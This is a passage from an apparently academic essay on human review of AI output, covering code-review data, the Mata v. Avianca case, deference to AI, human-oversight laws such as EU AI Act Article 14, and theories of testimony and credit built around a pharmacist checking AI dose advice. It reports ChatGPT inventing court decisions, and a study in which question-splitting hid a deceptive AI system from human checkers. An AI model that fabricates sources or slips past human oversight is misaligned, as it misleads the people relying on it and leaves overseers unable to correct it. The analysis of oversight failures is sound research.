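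He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were merged and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) both stayed roughly flat. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is weak evidence even for that, because reviewers help determine it. If they approved everything unread, nearly everything would be merged even if quality had dropped.

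Reverts are somewhat better evidence, because they come after the review. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Revert counts therefore exclude undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks of merging AI-written code, although the data could not show whether a fix involved the same files.

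Even if flat revert rates did mean that quality had held up, they would not show that the human reviewers were responsible. The AI reviewers may have taken over their work, or human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so losing some of it would make little difference. The company could have distinguished between these explanations by planting errors or auditing a sample of merged code.

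Reviewers tended to comment more on AI-written code than on code written by people, so they were not simply careless about it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones attracted about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those from people. These comparisons measure attention per change, so the number of changes receiving none could still have been growing.

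*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports broadly similar results for public code from 224 other organisations. Someone other than the developer reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a few very active developers may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated output, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

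### Reviewers without the means to check

More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the information, knowledge or authority to act on an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of an AI system. They argue that a person who intervenes must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. Without that control, people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it, which creates an illusion that somebody is in charge.

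A pharmacist's review adds little or nothing if her screen omits the strength of a syrup, however carefully she reads. The same is true if she spots a wrong dose but cannot stop the message.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they divided questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts on which the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on three tests of detecting deception. The model had split the conversations by subject matter, so if an AI system was giving suspicious advice about gardening, people answered questions about gardening and were not asked whether the system was behaving deceptively. Each of these tests contributed only a few questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the explanation is easy to check by reading the questions.

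Such reviewers reject correct drafts about as often as wrong ones, though they can look conscientious. A manager can also find the cause directly by showing a reviewer known errors and asking what on her screen would let her detect them.

### Approval without a check

Sometimes the records show a review that did not take place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Colleagues approved joint work by contributors with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than joint work by core members. The reverse was true for code that people wrote alone.

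A signature given without a review is more misleading than a missing review that is visible in the log, because the recipient takes the signature to mean that somebody has checked. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, for example, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry.

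In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. Judge Kevin Castel wrote in his June 2023 sanctions order that LoDuca had not read any of the cases cited in the filing, and he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The airline's lawyers had looked for the decisions and could not find them, so anyone on LoDuca's side could have discovered the problem with a short search. LoDuca had the training, authority and means to check, but he relied on Schwartz, whom he had known for years.

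By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions involving material that AI had invented. The count misses inventions that nobody noticed. It also includes many filings by people without a lawyer, so it is not a count of failed professional reviews. It cannot be used to calculate what share of invented citations lawyers catch, because nobody knows how many they removed before filing.

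Invented citations are unusually easy to expose because anyone can look up whether a decision exists. A signed document that misdescribes real decisions could have had just as little review, but a judge would need much longer to find the errors.

### The dilemma of deference

A reviewer can also add nothing while doing what seems best on the evidence. Suppose an AI system answers 97.5 per cent of dose questions correctly, and the pharmacist reviewing its drafts answers 94 per cent correctly when working alone. In every 1,000 questions, those that only the system gets right will outnumber those that only she gets right by 35, however much their errors overlap. So if she knows only that they disagree, she should accept the draft. But if she always does, 97.5 per cent of the released answers are correct, the same as without her. If she always follows her own judgement instead, the figure falls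 to 94 per cent.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could use a language model and 74 per cent for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the physicians with access would probably have done much better by copying its answers. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI also did not clearly outperform AI alone in a later trial of treatment decisions and in a 2026 trial of diagnosis. Written cases may understate what a physician can contribute, because there is no patient to examine.

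Philosophers had debated the same choice about human experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies to AI an argument that Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to the argument, if an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often if you replace your own reasons with its verdict, because weighing the two against each other would bring back some of your errors. Under this view, called preemptionism, the pharmacist would have nothing to do.

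Lange rejects it for AI. An AI system may have missed something that the user knows, and its good record may lead people to assume that it has considered everything. It also rarely shows the hesitation or faulty reasoning that would alert people to a human expert's mistake. In his total-evidence view, the system's output is a strong reason for a belief, which the user adds to other reasons. The user should withhold deference in four situations:

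- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer.

A pharmacist who is less accurate than the system on average can still help if she can recognise the cases where she is more accurate. She might know that the system has never been tested on newborns, or notice a kidney problem in a patient's record that was left out of the question. The Swedish radiologists had this kind of advantage when women reported symptoms that the software could not take into account.

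Whether the reply works in practice depends on how well the four conditions pick out wrong drafts. Suppose 25 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the conditions lead the pharmacist to examine 50 drafts, of which 15 are wrong. If she decides 80 per cent of these cases correctly, she fixes 12 wrong drafts and spoils seven correct ones, so five fewer wrong answers go out. If the conditions selected 50 drafts at random, only one or two would be wrong, and she would fix about one and spoil about ten. At 80 per cent accuracy, at least one in five of the drafts she examines must be wrong for her to fix as many as she spoils.

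The physicians in the dermatology study had good reason to doubt the assistant when none of its sources seemed to support its answer, since it was less accurate in those cases. But when a physician disagreed with an unsupported answer and only one of the two was right, the assistant was right 50 times and the physician 25. A physician who went back to her own answer whenever support was missing would therefore still have lost accuracy on average. Lange specifies when to stop deferring but not how to decide the case afterwards. It would be safer for the pharmacist to look up the dose in a source that neither she nor the system had used.

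The last part of the rule is harder to reconcile with the rest. If none of the four conditions applies, the pharmacist defers, even when she has looked at the same facts and reached a different answer. In those cases the total-evidence view gives the same result as preemptionism, and her review contributes nothing, so any wrong draft that looks normal will go out. Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors, which suggests that many wrong drafts look normal.

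Lange also argues that watching for exceptions will keep experts from losing their skills. He gives no evidence for this, and one could expect the opposite if exceptions are rare. To notice that a draft has overlooked something, the pharmacist has to think through the question herself. Each time she does and the draft turns out to be right, she has less reason to do it again.

Some errors are much more serious than others, so a pharmacist could also defer to the system on ordinary drafts and concentrate on possible overdoses of a few dangerous medicines. She would then have a reason to check even when the system is usually right.

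### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without requiring evidence that the reviewer catches errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them, and that the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms. Officials can say that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

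Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve those justifications. The proposal allows human reviewers, and an agency whose reviewers have a good record of catching planted errors could satisfy it.

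His first criticism does not hold for all human review. People improved on the AI system when they were better at the task, and the Swedish radiologists discarded hundreds of false alarms. But he is right that such results do not justify assuming that review will generally work. These laws also serve purposes other than accuracy. A person who loses a welfare benefit may want an official who can hear an objection, even if that official makes no fewer mistakes than the software.

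Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of Green's concerns. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

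These requirements would rule out the pharmacist who cannot stop a message, and probably the one whose screen leaves out essential information. They are much weaker against automation bias because, as the trial in Pakistan suggests, knowing about the bias may not prevent it. The same poor photograph may also mislead two people who confirm a match separately. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to measure the catch rate, so a provider could meet the article's design requirements with a reviewer who in practice approves everything.

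Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

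## What a recipient may believe, and who earns the credit

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts in the dose service are wrong, and the pharmacist corrects 70 of them and introduces no new errors. Her corrections raise the share of correct answers from 90 to 97 per cent. Patients see only the released answer on a screen and decide whether to believe it.

Ana uses this service and has never heard of the pharmacist. Ben uses a rival service that runs the same AI system and promises on its website that a pharmacist checks every answer. Nobody does, so only 90 per cent of the answers his service sends out are correct. Ana and Ben ask the same question about a child's syrup, and both get the right dose.

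### What the patient needs to know about the review

Externalists think that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. Process reliabilism is an externalist theory because it requires only that the process be reliable. On this view Ana is justified, and learning about the pharmacist would not make her belief any more reliable. Whether Ben is justified depends on how reliable the process must be. If it must be right just over half the time, he is justified too. If dose advice must be right 95 per cent of the time, only Ana is justified, and Ben's confidence in a pharmacist who does not exist doesn't change that.

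Internalists, who require a believer to have reasons she could become aware of by reflection, would probably reverse the verdicts. Ben has read a clear promise from a business that could get into trouble for breaking it, which is a fairly good reason even though the promise is false. Ana may have little more than a vague sense that the site looks professional. She may also know that companies seldom give out medical advice without some precautions, which would give her some reason, but she has less to go on than Ben.

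The externalist verdict is the better guide to how often the two services mislead people, but it is of little use to Ana when she is deciding what to do, because her screen would look the same if the pharmacist resigned. Schmidt and Blatt defend computational reliabilism's extra demand for reasons because nobody can tell that a process is reliable just by looking.

Ben's mistake can also make him worse off. Suppose ten answers in every 100 are wrong, and he would normally catch half of those by comparing each answer with the leaflet in the box. He would then act on five wrong answers. If he stops checking because he was promised a pharmacist, he acts on all ten.

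Some externalists could object to that too. Goldman considered a stricter version of his theory, quoted in Herbert (2025), *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*. It denies justification to a believer who had another reliable method available that would have changed her mind. On this version, Ben isn't justified in believing the service's answer if the dose is wrong and the leaflet would have shown this. If the dose is right, the leaflet would confirm it, so leaving it unread doesn't affect his justification. But Ben can't tell which case he is in without reading the leaflet, so as advice the stricter version comes close to "always read the leaflet".

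### Higher stakes and the need for certification

An answer that is 97 per cent likely to be right may be good enough for a question about a throat lozenge but not for one about a newborn's medicine. Schmidt and Blatt explain such differences with a well-known pair of cases about a bank. You go to make a deposit on Friday, find a long queue, and go home because you remember, correctly, that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would probably say that you knew the bank would be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they may say that you didn't know and should have checked, though your evidence is the same in both cases.

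Pragmatic encroachment is the idea that practical consequences can affect what someone knows. Schmidt and Blatt conclude from this idea that when the moral stakes are higher, a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable, and people who rely on it need more thorough reasons for thinking that it meets the higher standard.

Many epistemologists reject pragmatic encroachment. They can say that your belief about the bank is equally well supported in both cases, but that acting on it without checking is reckless in the second. The dispute makes little practical difference to a parent holding a syringe, because on either view she should confirm a newborn's dose before giving it.

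Schmidt and Blatt add that an assessment may need to separate kinds of error and groups of people. A single figure can hide a large difference. If nine-tenths of the questions concern adults and older children, and the service gets 99 per cent of those right, it can advertise 97 per cent accuracy overall while getting only 79 per cent right on questions about infants, where the stakes are highest.

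A parent cannot find this out for herself. Even if she knows that a pharmacist reviews the answers, she doesn't know how many drafts the pharmacist reads in an hour or whether the screen shows the child's weight. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users, and most people affected by a system, have to rely on certifiers, which are institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and whose work other experts scrutinise. An individual expert might do this instead, but people without expertise find it hard to pick a good one.

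Schmidt and Blatt say that developers should also give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main design choices and components, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and how they have addressed those problems. Certification also has to cover the people who use the system and their training. For the dose service, it would have to include the pharmacist's working conditions as well as the AI system's test results. Schmidt and Blatt suggest that certifiers may sometimes need something like a clinical trial.

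This moves the problem of trust from the service to the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies can usually trust certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct, but they offer no evidence about how often certifiers are right. A certifier can at least run checks that a patient cannot, such as planting errors or comparing a sample of answers with an independent panel's. If it does neither and only confirms that a pharmacist is on the rota, its certificate gives Ana little more reason for trust than the promise on the rival's website gives Ben. A certificate should also lapse when the service changes its AI model.

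### Whether patients should check the answers themselves

Many philosophers of testimony think hearers have to monitor speakers. On Fricker's version, a hearer must be disposed to notice signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, whether or not the speaker shows any. Goldberg illustrates the worry behind this view with Polyanna, who believes everything anyone tells her. Even when a speaker tells her the truth, it seems odd to say she knows it, because she would have believed a lie as readily.

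Herbert argues that if reliability is what matters, this monitoring is redundant. Suppose a jar contains 90 red marbles and ten blue ones. Someone who examines each marble before choosing will tend to pick red, but so will someone wearing a blindfold. Similarly, if most of what people say is true, someone who believes it without monitoring will tend to form true beliefs. Herbert thinks most of it is true, because liars feel guilty, anger those they deceive and risk losing their reputation or the help of others.

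He supports the argument with research on lie detection. In a typical experiment half the speakers lie, and people tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance. Timothy Levine and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the share of honest statements. So monitoring may work well enough in ordinary life, where honesty is common, but believing everybody also works there.

Herbert argues that a method can be preferable without being necessary for knowledge, so a supporter of monitoring could not establish that hearers must monitor just by pointing out that careful hearers do better than credulous ones. If Katya remembers what she ate three nights ago and tells Fatima, then Fatima can know it without consulting Katya's food diary, even though the diary would reduce the risk of error. Requiring the most reliable method available would have the strange result that, once there were spectacles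 that improved on normal eyesight, people without them would no longer know what they saw.

Herbert's explanation of why speakers are reliable doesn't apply to an AI system, which has no friends to lose and, as far as anyone knows, feels no guilt. It applies better to the pharmacist, who could lose her job. But the marble argument still applies, because it depends only on the proportions in the jar. If 97 per cent of the released answers are correct, a patient who believes all of them will be right 97 per cent of the time, regardless of what made them correct.

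The original argument has a gap, however. Herbert infers from most speakers' honesty that most of what they say is true, but honest people also make mistakes. Wrong answers about doses are nearly always mistakes, not lies, so honesty alone would not make the service reliable. For the same reason, studies of how well people spot liars provide little evidence about how well parents spot a wrong dose.

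A formula from Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, helps to show what a patient's own checking could add. Iizuka supposes that a source is right with probability *a*, and that a recipient correctly tells true statements from false ones with probability *b*, whichever kind she is looking at. The share of her beliefs that are true is then:

If a source is right 60 per cent of the time and a recipient judges 90 per cent of its statements correctly, about 93 per cent of the resulting beliefs are true. Iizuka uses this to argue that people might form mostly true beliefs from a poor AI system, but warns that nobody yet knows how well they filter AI output.

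Few patients could judge doses that well. Suppose Ana judges 60 per cent of them correctly. If she filtered 1,000 answers from a source that was right 60 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of her beliefs would be true, a gain of nine points over believing them all. If she filters 1,000 of the pharmacist's released answers, she believes 582 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so 98 per cent of her beliefs are true. That is a gain of only one point, and she rejects 388 correct answers to get it, so an amateur who doubts every answer after good review does more harm than good.

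Checks that use the patient's own information are not redundant, because they catch errors that the earlier review is likely to miss. Ana knows how much her child weighs and which of two syrups is in the cupboard. If the answer mentions the wrong weight or strength, she can notice at once, but the pharmacist may have had no way to.

Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, describes a related weakness in groups that act as gatekeepers. Members check information carefully when it comes from outside, then accept it from one another with little checking. This saves effort, but a falsehood that one member lets in can spread through the whole group, and a truth that one member wrongly rejects may never reach the others. Stricter checks inside the group would reduce these risks but give up the saved effort. One of Ólafsson's conditions for justified gatekeeping is that the group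 belong to a community of connected groups. Patients have something similar if they can compare a surprising answer with a leaflet or ask a different pharmacist.

Herbert accepts that Polyanna may know what people tell her if she lives among honest people. Anyone who disagrees, he says, has to appeal to something other than reliability, such as a requirement to form beliefs rationally. This seems right, and it brings back the internalist's demand for reasons. A Polyanna who uses the reviewed service will be right as often as other patients while the pharmacist is there. If the pharmacist left, she would go on believing everything, including a suggestion to give a baby forty tablets.

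### Whose word the patient takes

Suppose the pharmacist signs an answer "Checked and approved by M. Okafor, pharmacist". If she has worked out the dose and intends the patient to rely on her, the signed answer is ordinary testimony, even though the AI system chose the words. The patient can ask her to explain the answer, and complain to her if it is wrong. According to Ólafsson, Goldberg regards this right to refer challenges back to the speaker as a feature of testimonial knowledge.

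Now suppose the pharmacist reads the draft just as carefully and lets it pass, but Ana sees no sign that a pharmacist was involved. The answer is just as likely to be right, but Ana cannot take the pharmacist's word for it, because the pharmacist has not given it to her. At most she is taking the service's word, and if she wonders why the dose is so low, she doesn't know whom to ask.

Having to sign may also make the pharmacist read more carefully, because the pressures that Herbert describes are stronger when people can trace a mistake to a named person. That is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, and the lawyer who signed a filing full of invented citations shows that a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has read the document.

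### Testimony, instrument reading or something else

It is less clear what a patient relies on when nobody has approved the answer. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that such an answer is not testimony as most philosophers understand it. They expect a testifier to intend to tell someone something, to be responsible for its truth and to be the kind of thing that can be trusted, and Freiman thinks that machines meet none of these conditions. Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" for similar reasons. Since theories of instruments do not deal with sentences, Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source in ordinary language.

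The new category describes a chatbot's answer accurately, but as Iizuka points out, nobody has worked out when a technology-based belief is justified. The older categories do have conditions. Sosa requires an instrument to be reliable and its user to have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as experience or somebody's recommendation. For testimony, Tyler Burge thinks we may accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless we have stronger reasons not to, because we can presume that its source is rational. So Ana needs some basis for relying on the service if the answer she received is an instrument reading, but she may need none if it is testimony.

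John Symons and Ramón Alvarado observe that people who hear a hurricane is coming trust the meteorologists who interpret the weather models, not the models' raw output. Freiman replies that chatbots are different because users read their output directly. In the dose service, however, the pharmacist stands between the AI system and the patient, much as a meteorologist stands between the models and the public. She can intend to inform the patient and take responsibility for the answer, so an answer she has read and signed can meet Freiman's own conditions for testimony.

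Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the recipient treats the output. A recipient who takes a statement at face value treats its source as a testifier, while one who draws a different conclusion from it treats the source as an instrument, as when someone reads 1:55 on a clock they know is ten minutes fast and concludes that it is 1:45. Iizuka does the latter with ChatGPT, which sometimes translated "reliabilism" into Japanese with the wrong technical term. A user who has seen the same mistakes many times can substitute the right term.

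On this account the same draft can be an instrument reading for the pharmacist and testimony for the patient. Suppose the pharmacist has learned that the AI system tends to give the adult interval when a question omits the child's age. She treats "every four hours" as a sign that the age may be missing, and checks whether it is. Ana, reading the released answer, simply believes it. Iizuka notes that an instrument used in this way needs to be stable more than it needs to be accurate. A fast clock, for example, is useful only if it is fast by the same amount every day. This suggests another reason why a new model can make a good reviewer worse, since the quirks she has learned to correct for may be gone.

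Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that people have a good way to decide when to believe a chatbot. He considers five methods that work for other sources. Readers can rely on a source's authority, but he thinks a chatbot has none, because it represents how people talk and not how things are. They can ask whether the text sounds expert, but a chatbot sounds expert whether or not it is right. They can reject obviously absurd claims, but a plausible claim may still be false. They can test the source on something they already know. When Magnus tried this with ChatGPT, it gave a good description of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, then got a closely related but obscure thesis badly wrong. Finally, they can compare several sources, but he wonders why one of them should be a chatbot.

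His example comes from a version of ChatGPT available in 2023, and the claim that chatbots model only talk is controversial. A drafting system that looks up each dose in a reference database might be more consistent than the one he tested. But his worry about style applies fully to the dose service. Ana's reviewed answer and Ben's unreviewed one come from the same AI system and probably read alike, so neither patient can tell from the text whether anyone checked it.

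Careful review can supply the authority that Magnus finds missing, provided the patient knows about the review. The reviewer then faces some of the problems Magnus raises. He observes that he can tell facts from guesses when he edits his own rough draft, but a chatbot's draft doesn't mark the difference. Someone editing the chatbot's draft has to either check its claims or believe them, and a pharmacist who only improves the wording has in effect believed them.

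### Credit for getting the dose right

Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, argues that to say someone knows something is partly to credit them with being right. This explains why a correct lucky guess is not knowledge. As Ólafsson sets out the theory, a person knows something only if her own reliable abilities are an important part of why she came to believe the truth. Ana clearly meets this condition if she works out the dose from a table and her child's weight, but it is less clear that she does if she reads an answer from the service.

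In Lackey's objection to the theory, a man called Morris arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city extremely well and gives him perfect directions. Morris seems to know the way, but the stranger's knowledge explains his true belief far better than anything Morris did. If so, people can know things without deserving credit for them.

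Lowering the standard so that Morris gets credit creates a different problem, which Ólafsson illustrates with a doctor who once mixed up two pages of a textbook and so mistakes the symptoms of one disease for those of another. Her patient Bob has the second disease, but his unusual symptoms look like those of the first, so her mistake leads her to the correct diagnosis. Bob believes her, but by most accounts he doesn't know he has the disease, because the diagnosis is right by luck. Yet if Morris earns credit just by trusting a stranger, Bob should also earn it by trusting his doctor.

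Greco first replied that the Chicago story leaves out whether Morris has an ability to choose informants. He argued that Morris gets both credit and knowledge if he used such an ability, and so would have avoided a drunk or an obvious tourist, but gets neither if he would have believed anybody. Ólafsson finds this unconvincing because even a sensible Morris contributes much less than the stranger. Lackey (2009) examines several such replies and concludes that they all fail and that the credit view is false. Even *Risk Sensitive Credit* (2019), which defends a modified version of the view, accepts that her criticism has been hard to overcome.

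Riggs (2009), in *Two problems of easy credit*, answers her by distinguishing two senses of credit. Someone can deserve praise for a success, or the success can simply be attributable to them. Ana deserves no praise for believing what she read, but if she entered the child's weight correctly and understood the answer, her true belief may still be attributable to her. This makes it easier to say that she knows the dose, but she still isn't the main reason she is right. If credit goes to the main reason, it must go to someone or something else.

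The AI system is an obvious candidate for the credit, since 900 of the 970 correct answers in every 1,000 were already correct as drafts. Vaesen (2011), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, argues that when people think with the help of artefacts, the artefact may be the most important reason they reach the truth, so the knower earns little or no credit. He takes this to refute the credit theory. But the AI system may not be able to earn credit itself. It can be the reason an answer is correct, as a good thermometer can be the reason a temperature reading is correct, but we don't normally think the thermometer deserves credit.

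The pharmacist has the strongest claim to credit for the 70 answers she corrected. The other 900 correct answers would have been right without her. So although she deserves credit for making the service more reliable, only about 7 per cent of the correct answers are correct because she changed them.

### Sharing the credit

In Greco's later work, speaker and hearer can earn credit together. According to Ólafsson, Greco now distinguishes between finding something out and receiving knowledge that somebody else already has. In the second case, the speaker must know the fact and intend to pass it on, the hearer must understand and share that intention, and the two must act together to carry it out. Their joint effort then earns the credit, so Morris doesn't need to have contributed more than the stranger.

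This works quite well for an answer that the pharmacist has checked and signed. She knows the dose and wants the patient to learn it, and the patient reads the answer for that purpose. It does not work when the pharmacist stays hidden, because Ana can't share an intention with someone she has never heard of. Perhaps Ana and the service act together instead, but that requires explaining how the service can know something when its AI system may have no beliefs and its owner has never seen the question. Ólafsson objects more generally that people can pass on knowledge without any shared intention.

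Another approach credits whoever first found out the fact. Ólafsson considers a farmer who tells a journalist when his stall is open, so that a newspaper reader learns the opening hours. The reader knows them, and the farmer earns the credit. But Ólafsson thinks a case of Graham's, similar to Lackey's teacher who rejects evolution, defeats this proposal. In Graham's case, a teacher who is an expert on fossils finds one on a school trip that proves ancient humans lived nearby. She tells her pupils so without believing it herself, and they seem to learn something nobody knew before.

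An AI draft could have the same structure. Suppose the system correctly calculates a dose that nobody has calculated before, for a patient with an unusual combination of age, weight and kidney function, and the pharmacist approves it without reading it. If the system has no beliefs, the patient is the first person to know the dose.

Ólafsson's solution is to require less. When someone learns by testimony, somebody in the chain must have achieved "cognitive contact with reality" through ability. This contact need not amount to knowledge or even belief. The teacher achieved it by examining the fossil. For the dose service, the researchers who established safe doses might qualify, if the chain goes back that far. But they would qualify equally for Ana's service and for Ben's, so we couldn't use this condition to compare the two services or to tell whether a pharmacist has done anything. Ólafsson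 offers it only as a necessary condition.

### Reliability without a deserving individual

Suppose the dose service replaces its pharmacist with three checkers. One sees only the amount of medicine and the child's weight, another only the interval between doses, and the third only the list of other medicines the child takes. Of the 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000, 40 give the wrong amount, 40 give the wrong interval and 20 overlook an interaction. Each checker corrects 70 per cent of the errors in her own part and introduces no new ones. They correct 28, 28 and 14 drafts respectively, or 70 in total, so 97 per cent of the released answers are right, as before.

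None of the checkers has seen a complete answer, and none could honestly tell Ana that hers is correct. Removing any one of them would leave the service between 94 and 96 per cent reliable, so no single checker accounts for most of the improvement. The AI system wrote the answer but is only 90 per cent reliable on its own. The manager who divided up the work has never read Ana's question, and Ana only read the answer.

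It seems fair to credit the whole team with the rate of correct answers. It is harder to credit the team with this particular success, since the draft may have been right from the start and three people may each have only glanced at a third of it. On Greco's original theory, Ana might not know the dose, even though her belief is as likely to be true as when one pharmacist read every word.
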